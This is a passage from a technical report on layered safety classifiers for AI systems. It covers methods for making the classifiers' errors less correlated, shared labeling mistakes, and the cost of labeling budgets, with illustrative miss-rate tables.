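In a veto stack, where either classifier can block a prompt, training the classifiers to disagree would do damage mainly by causing false alarms. If one classifier misses a harmful prompt, the other can still block it, but a harmless prompt is blocked if either one labels it harmful. Forced disagreement could therefore reduce how often both classifiers miss a harmful prompt at fixed thresholds, yet let more harmful prompts through than ordinary training when thresholds are set to give the same false-alarm rate.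 None of these experiments made that comparison.

However, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2022) report in *Deep Negative Correlation Classification* that their version of the method works well for deep classifiers, even when the members share a backbone to save computation. Abe and colleagues also studied only ensembles that average probabilities, so their findings may not apply to Anthropic's system, which averages log-odds. This difference is unlikely to make full joint training work, because Jeffares and colleagues found that it also fails when raw scores are averaged. In their review of earlier work, Abe and colleagues found significant gains only for small networks or when the members had additional data to learn from.

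### Disagreeing only on unlabeled examples

The next two methods train every member to fit all the labeled examples and to disagree with the other members only on additional, unlabeled data.

The idea suits pools in which a classifier can fit the labels without learning to recognize harm. Suppose all the harmful prompts in a pool are long role-plays and all the harmless ones are short questions. A classifier that measures length fits the labels as well as one that recognizes harm, and it is easier to learn. Retraining with another seed, or on a random half of the pool, would probably produce the same shortcut. The two classifiers would disagree on unlabeled prompts that include long harmless stories and short harmful questions.

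Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train a first classifier in the usual way. The second learns from the same labels but also pays a penalty on each unlabeled example. If the two classifiers' scores there are *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the penalty is

−log(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) + (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>).

The penalty is 1.71 when both classifiers give a score of 0.9, and 0.20 when the second gives 0.1 instead. The method, called D-BAT, did well at recognizing tumors in images from hospitals absent from the labeled data. A single ordinary network was 80.3% accurate, and the better of two D-BAT networks reached 93.1%. The D-BAT networks were trained with unlabeled images from the test hospital itself. When those images came from a different hospital, the better network was 88.8% accurate. On photographs of household objects,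 the method made no clear difference.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) puts several output layers, or heads, on one shared backbone. Its method, DivDis, trains the heads to make statistically independent predictions on the unlabeled examples, a weaker requirement than making opposite predictions. It then keeps the head that does best on a few newly labeled examples (16 in most experiments), chosen from those the heads disagree on most.

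In one test, every waterbird in the labeled photographs was over water and every landbird over land. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each classifier handled worst. An ordinary two-member ensemble scored 34.8%. Keeping the better of its two members raised this only to 36.0%, because both had learned to classify by background. DivDis scored 82.4%.

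These gains depend heavily on the unlabeled data. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied how often the shortcut predicted the correct label on the unlabeled examples. D-BAT worked best when the shortcut was always wrong, and DivDis when it was right half the time. When the data departed from these conditions, accuracy fell by up to 30 points. Using the second-best network design or pretraining method instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and training more than two members brought no meaningful improvement.

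This would be harder with safety data. Nearly all real traffic is harmless, so a second classifier trained by D-BAT to contradict a good first one on ordinary traffic would learn to flag most of it. The developer would instead need unlabeled prompts that are hard to classify, and finding them requires already knowing something about where the classifiers go wrong. Pagliardini and colleagues also warn that the method fails if unlabeled examples are easy to tell apart from labeled ones. The second classifier can then give the same answers as the first on prompts that resemble the labeled examples and the opposite answers on everything else, without learning anything new about harm.

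A stack also uses every classifier, whereas DivDis keeps one head and discards the rest, and the best D-BAT figure above is for the better of two networks. In a veto stack, a classifier that had learned the shortcut would remain and block long harmless stories. The published accuracies therefore suggest how to find one good classifier, but are little evidence of how often two would miss the same case.

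### Wrong labels and missing harms

Like a random split, most of these methods leave labeling mistakes in every classifier's training data. D-BAT and DivDis even require each classifier to fit the labeled examples, including the mistakes, before it may disagree with the others on other data.

Suppose the labeling team marks one kind of dangerous question as harmless. These questions make up 1% of harmful cases, and both classifiers in the running example miss all of them. Each classifier misses 5% of harmful cases overall, so it misses about 4% of the rest. Even if the remaining misses were independent, the joint miss rate would be 1.2%, compared with 0.25% if all misses were independent. If the same team labels the test set, the mislabeled questions count as harmless, so the measured joint miss rate is 0.16%.

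Classifiers trained on the same pool are less certain to all miss harms that are absent from it. One with a different backbone may recognize a weapon missing from the pool by drawing on its own pretraining and what it has learned about similar weapons. But in Anthropic's system, the probe and the fine-tuned classifier both depended on synthetic data from the same process, so they shared its gaps. Fixed rules avoid the pool's labels and gaps, but the people who write them may work from the same policy as the labelers and overlook the same things.

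Disagreement between classifiers can help a developer find some of these flaws. The developer can select prompts from real traffic that two classifiers score very differently, much as DivDis chooses its 16 examples, and have human labelers review them. This method misses prompts that both classifiers confidently pass because they learned the same wrong label.

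## Labeling budgets: cost studies and a worked allocation

A developer who can pay for a second set of 40,000 labeled exchanges doesn't have to split the first, so each classifier keeps its accuracy and has its own training examples. Whether this is worth the money depends on what a second set costs and what else the money could buy.

### What a second dataset costs

Labels are usually the largest cost. Labelers for *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, took about 2.5 minutes for a single question and answer and 6 minutes for a longer conversation. The project paid undergraduates $5 an hour, crowdworkers $10 and doctoral students $15. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) paid 50 students $18 an hour to label and translate text in seven Southeast Asian languages. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) describes an Indian safety project that paid about $13.50 an hour, roughly ten times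 the industry rate there.

At 2.5 minutes and $16 an hour, one verdict costs about 67 cents, and three verdicts on the same exchange cost $2. At that price, 40,000 exchanges would cost $80,000 and take 5,000 hours of work. (These figures are illustrative, like those in the later worked examples.)

Labels can be much cheaper. For *MetaHarm*, Jo and Wojcieszak (2025) paid crowdworkers $6,000 to label about 20,000 YouTube videos three times each, or 10 cents a label. The workers spent a median of 44 seconds per video, and their agreement was poor, at 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

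A second team also has to be found, trained and supervised. *SEA-SafeguardBench* ran a trial round and paid even the candidates who failed it. For *Directed Social Regard* (2026), a study of how online texts treat people and topics, researchers hired four temporary workers through a staffing agency. Each worked about 20 hours a week for eight weeks at $15 an hour, for a total of about $9,600 in wages. The researchers also needed two ethics approvals because the texts could be distressing, and they held group sessions to refine the definitions.

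Quality checks add to labeling costs. For *AEGIS* (2024), a safety dataset from Nvidia, project leads rechecked at least 15% of the items that three labelers had completed. Labelers also had a full working day between batches to correct their own work and attended group training about every two weeks. For its successor, *Aegis2.0*, 12 labelers produced 86,736 annotations, and a separate team audited 10% to 15% of each batch.

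Separate guidelines are harder to budget for. Two teams that follow the same document share its mistakes, but if each team has its own, they may define harm differently, and a veto stack would then block whatever either definition forbids. A developer probably needs one agreed policy, with different people writing the explanations and examples for each team.

Items on hazardous subjects cost far more. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) contains 4,157 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which experts wrote for over $200,000 in total, or at least $48 each. At that price, the roughly 3,000 harmful cases needed to show that a joint miss rate is below 0.1% would cost $144,000, more than the labels for all 40,000 ordinary exchanges. This is only a rough guide, because writing a multiple-choice question differs from writing or labeling a harmful prompt.

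The whole stack also needs a test set, and its labels must be better than the training labels. For their Chinese test set, Chen and colleagues had three people label each of 5,720 items and a safety expert confirm the majority verdict, for a total of 17,160 labels and 5,720 expert checks. To distinguish a joint miss rate of 3.1% from one of 2.1%, a developer would need about 4,000 harmful cases for each arrangement, or fewer if both run on the same cases.

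### Labels from language models

A language model could do the second team's work for less. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with professional reviewers on 1,500 social media videos. The reviewers cost $974, or 65 cents a video, and had an F1 of 0.98. The models cost between $25 and $459 and had F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.91. The comparison somewhat favored the reviewers, because a senior member of their own team judged their accuracy. Newer models may also have narrowed the gap.

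The models' shared errors matter more for a stack. All six classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, so using several models to label separate datasets could put the same mistake in each. The human reviewer labeled that video correctly but missed that a video about a fictional serial killer belonged in the death and injury category, which every model recognized. Mixing human and model labels might therefore make the mistakes more independent than mixing labels from different models.

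Jo and Wojcieszak paid about $3,500 to run GPT-4-Turbo three times on each of their videos, a little over half the cost of the crowdworkers. Their comparison of both sets of labels with those of trained students shows how far separate sets of labels can diverge.

| Labelers | Videos labeled harmful | Score against the students' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ten trained students | 78% | – |
| Crowdworkers, majority of three | 65% | 0.52 |
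| GPT-4-Turbo, majority of three runs | 54% | 0.70 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so even after a majority vote, the crowdworkers' verdicts hardly matched the students'. All three groups agreed on only 29% of the videos. If a developer trained one classifier on the students' labels and another on the model's, their errors would probably be less correlated, but much of the difference would come from what each group counts as harmful.

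### Repeated labels against new examples

Money for a second set of labels could also go toward labeling the first set again. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, worked out when that pays. If each labeler is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, the majority of three is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 0.7 this is 78%, and for *p* = 0.9 it is 97%. More accurate labels help a classifier most where its learning curve has flattened, while new examples help more where the curve is steep. In one of their experiments, with simulated labelers who were right 60% of the time, relabeling 100 examples improved the classifier more than labeling new ones. When the labelers were right 80% of the time and there were only 50 examples to relabel, labeling new examples helped more.

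The cost of obtaining unlabeled examples matters too. Sheng and colleagues tested a case in which obtaining an example costs three times as much as labeling it once. If a label costs 1 unit, an example costs 8 units with five labels and 4 with one, so the same budget buys half as many five-label examples. With labelers who were right 60% of the time, five labels per example still gave better classifiers than one on 11 of 12 datasets and tied on the other.

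For safety data, this means the number of verdicts per example should depend on the source. An exchange from user logs costs almost nothing to obtain, so collecting three verdicts on each one instead of one cuts the number of examples a fixed budget covers to a third. If an exchange from a paid attacker costs $20, three verdicts raise its total cost from $20.67 to $22, and the same budget covers only 6% fewer examples.

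Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, argue for labeling once whenever unlabeled examples are free. Their method trains a classifier, estimates each labeler's reliability from how often the labeler agrees with it, and then retrains with more weight on reliable labelers. For a fixed total number of labels, their upper limit on the classifier's avoidable error is proportional to

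√*r* / (1 − 2β),

where *r* is the number of labels per example and β is the average weight that the combined labels put on the wrong answer. More labels per example raise the numerator, because they leave fewer examples, but they also lower β. The table gives values calculated from the formula, where lower is better.

| Labeler accuracy | One label each | Three labels each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.6 | 1.9 |
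| 82.5% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 70% | 6.3 | 4.7 |

Khetan and colleagues therefore conclude that one label per example is best when labelers are more than 82.5% accurate. Their experiments favored single labels even with much worse labelers. In one simulation on small photographs, only a fifth of the labelers were reliable and the rest guessed, yet error was lowest when each image was labeled once so that as many images as possible could be labeled. A standard method of combining labels, which can't judge labelers from single labels, did better with five labels per image than with one.

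Safety labelers may be close to the threshold. In *Aegis2.0*, each item had at least three annotations and labelers agreed about 74% of the time. If that figure described yes-or-no verdicts with independent errors, each labeler would be right about 85% of the time. Under Khetan and colleagues' rule, the project might then have trained a better classifier by labeling three times as many items once each. But its labelers chose among many categories of harm, which makes agreement harder, and their errors were probably not independent.

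*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), a study of emotion labels, also found that spreading labels over more items worked better than concentrating them on fewer. This held for all 15 simulated budgets for predicting how a panel of people would label each item. Extra labels on the same item had diminishing value. On one of the three datasets, the first additional label reduced the prediction loss by 0.58 and the next by 0.22.

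Test sets can instead need many ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed total number of ratings, comparisons between two models could be more reproducible with fewer items and as many as 100 ratings on each. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that on two datasets, one of them about chatbot safety, some measures needed 40 to 100 ratings per item. Those measures compare models with the whole spread of raters' opinions. Counting joint misses takes more prompts, because a few dozen heavily rated ones are too few to reliably measure an event that happens in 2% of cases.

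### How a second team exposes systematic mistakes

Taking the majority vote of repeated labels quickly reduces random errors. If labelers err independently with probability *e*, each additional vote multiplies the majority's error by roughly √(4*e*(1 − *e*)), or 0.6 when *e* is 10%. This rate appears in the proofs of *Minority Reports* (2025), a study of labeling costs.

Collecting more votes does not correct labels when the whole team has misunderstood a rule. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) treats asking the same labeler again as equivalent to asking several people. This may hold for slips of attention, but a labeler who has misread the policy will give the same wrong answer each time. Sheng and colleagues expected real labelers to make correlated errors, but left these out of their simulations.

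Khetan and colleagues' results on real labels hint at this limit. They trained classifiers to recognize objects in photographs, each labeled by about nine people. Using all the labels, their method reached an F1 of 0.451, slightly better than majority vote at 0.433. The same kind of classifier reached 0.512 when trained on the dataset's final, corrected labels. Nine independent labels should have removed most random errors, so some of the remaining gap probably came from mistakes that labelers had in common. Their method could even make such mistakes worse, because a classifier trained mostly on the wrong answer would rate the few labelers who got it right as unreliable.

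Labelers also disagree because they apply different thresholds. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), labelers marked the words that justified their verdicts on social media posts. Many pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive had marked largely the same words, and some had marked exactly the same ones, a pattern carelessness wouldn't produce. More votes would settle each case in favor of the larger group, but a developer has to decide in the policy what the threshold should be.

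A second team can expose the first team's systematic mistakes by labeling some of the same exchanges. In the earlier example, one team marks one kind of dangerous question, 1% of harmful cases, as harmless. If the developer gives both teams the same 2,000 exchanges, half of them harmful, about ten will be of the misread kind. If each team also mislabels a random 5% of exchanges, they will disagree on about 190 others. The ten are easy to overlook in that list, but they all concern one subject, and in nearly all of them only the second team says "harmful", whereas in the random disagreements it may be either team. Sorting the disagreements by subject and by which team said "harmful" would probably reveal the problem.

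At $2 per exchange, this audit costs $4,000, or 5% of what a full second dataset would. But if the misread kind of exchange were ten times rarer, the audit would contain only about one example. An audit like this also can't reveal a mistake that both teams make.

Disagreements between models can help decide where to spend a relabeling budget. Chen and colleagues had two models label responses and sent those on which they disagreed to a stronger model. A guard fine-tuned on these harder examples was 86.5% accurate, compared with 85.6% for one fine-tuned on examples where the two models agreed. Sheng and colleagues found a larger benefit from selecting which examples to relabel. With labelers who were right 60% of the time, relabeling in strict rotation gave an average accuracy of 73.7% across 12 datasets. Relabeling the examples with the highest uncertainty, based on both their existing labels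 and a trained model's predictions, gave 79.5%.

### The running example as a budget

The table below compares ways to allocate 40,000 or 80,000 labels in a veto stack. It uses the earlier illustrative learning curve, with the miss rate for 20,000 examples rounded to 6%, and φ of 0.6 for classifiers that share all their data. For fully separate data, it includes a favorable φ of 0.3 and an unfavorable φ of 0.55.

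In a partly shared design, both classifiers train on the same 20,000 examples and each also trains on 10,000 of its own, so each learns from 30,000 and misses 5.4%. The table uses an assumed value of φ for this design, midway between the values for shared and separate data.

The last column shows the results after adjusting each layer's threshold so that every arrangement blocks 1.4% of harmless cases in total. The calculation assumes that scores are normally distributed and that false alarms are as correlated as misses.

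| Arrangement | Labels | φ | Each layer misses | Stack misses, same thresholds | Stack misses, same total false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 40,000 | – | 5.0% | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| Two, both on all the data | 40,000 | 0.6 | 5.0% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Two, disjoint halves | 40,000 | 0.3 | 6.0% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Two, disjoint halves | 40,000 | 0.55 | 6.0% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Two, partly shared | 40,000 | 0.45 | 5.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
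| Two, partly shared | 40,000 | 0.575 | 5.4% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| One classifier | 80,000 | – | 4.2% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Two, both on all the data | 80,000 | 0.6 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Two, separate 40,000 each | 80,000 | 0.3 | 5.0% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Two, separate 40,000 each | 80,000 | 0.55 | 5.0% | 2.9% | 2.9% |

Training a second classifier on the same 40,000 examples reduces misses about as much as doubling the labels for a single classifier. The miss rates are 3.1% and 3.2%, respectively, at the same false alarm rate. The second classifier takes more computation but needs no new labels, so a developer should probably try it before paying $80,000 for more data.

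A developer who buys a second dataset, for a total of 80,000 labels, still has to choose between training each classifier on its own 40,000 and training both on all 80,000. Separate data is clearly better if φ is 0.3 and worse if φ is 0.55. Its largest improvement, from 3.1% to 1.7%, is over two classifiers that share only 40,000 labels, half the total used for separate training. When the two classifiers share all 80,000, the improvement is from 2.6% to 1.7%.

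At equal thresholds, the partly shared design has about half the benefit of disjoint halves if separation works well and about a third of the harm if it doesn't. The assumed φ of 0.45 may be optimistic, since two-thirds of each classifier's examples are shared. If φ were 0.5, the stack would miss 2.8% instead of 2.6%. The rare harms and the harmless examples closest to them are natural candidates for the shared part.

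### What changes the ranking

The ranking depends mostly on φ and how steep the learning curve is. The next table shows, for three values of the curve's exponent *b*, the value φ must stay below for each design to beat full sharing with the same number of labels and the same thresholds.

| Design | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.3 | *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint halves of 40,000 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
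| Partly shared, 40,000 in all | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Separate 40,000 each, 80,000 in all | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

If φ is 0.45 after a split into halves, the stack misses 2.5% on the flattest of these curves and 3.2% on the steepest. With full sharing it misses 3.1%, so splitting is better on the flattest curve and slightly worse on the steepest.

The fixed cost of a second team matters less than one might expect. With $160,000, a developer could have one team label 80,000 exchanges at $2 each, and two classifiers trained on all of them would miss 2.6%. A second team's recruiting, guidelines and training would come out of the same budget, and the two teams would split the remaining labels equally.

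| Fixed cost of the second team | Labels from each team | Each layer misses | φ must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40,000 | 5.0% | 0.50 |
| $40,000 | 30,000 | 5.4% | 0.46 |
| $80,000 | 20,000 | 5.9% | 0.41 |
| $120,000 | 10,000 | 7.1% | 0.32 |

Even when the fixed cost takes half the budget, the required φ falls only from 0.50 to 0.41, because the learning curve is fairly flat in this range. On a steeper curve, or with a smaller budget, the same fixed cost would lower the required φ further. The table also doesn't count the mistakes a second team may uncover, and finding them could be the better reason to hire one.

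These break-even values assume that thresholds stay the same, which favors separate data. With 40,000 separate labels per layer and no fixed cost, holding the total false-alarm rate at 1.4% lowers the break-even φ from 0.50 to 0.46 if false alarms are as correlated as misses, and to 0.36 if they are independent. If the layers train on disjoint halves of 40,000 labels and false alarms are independent, the stack misses 2.7% at a φ of 0.3 and 4.5% at 0.55, compared with 3.8% for a single classifier trained on all 40,000.
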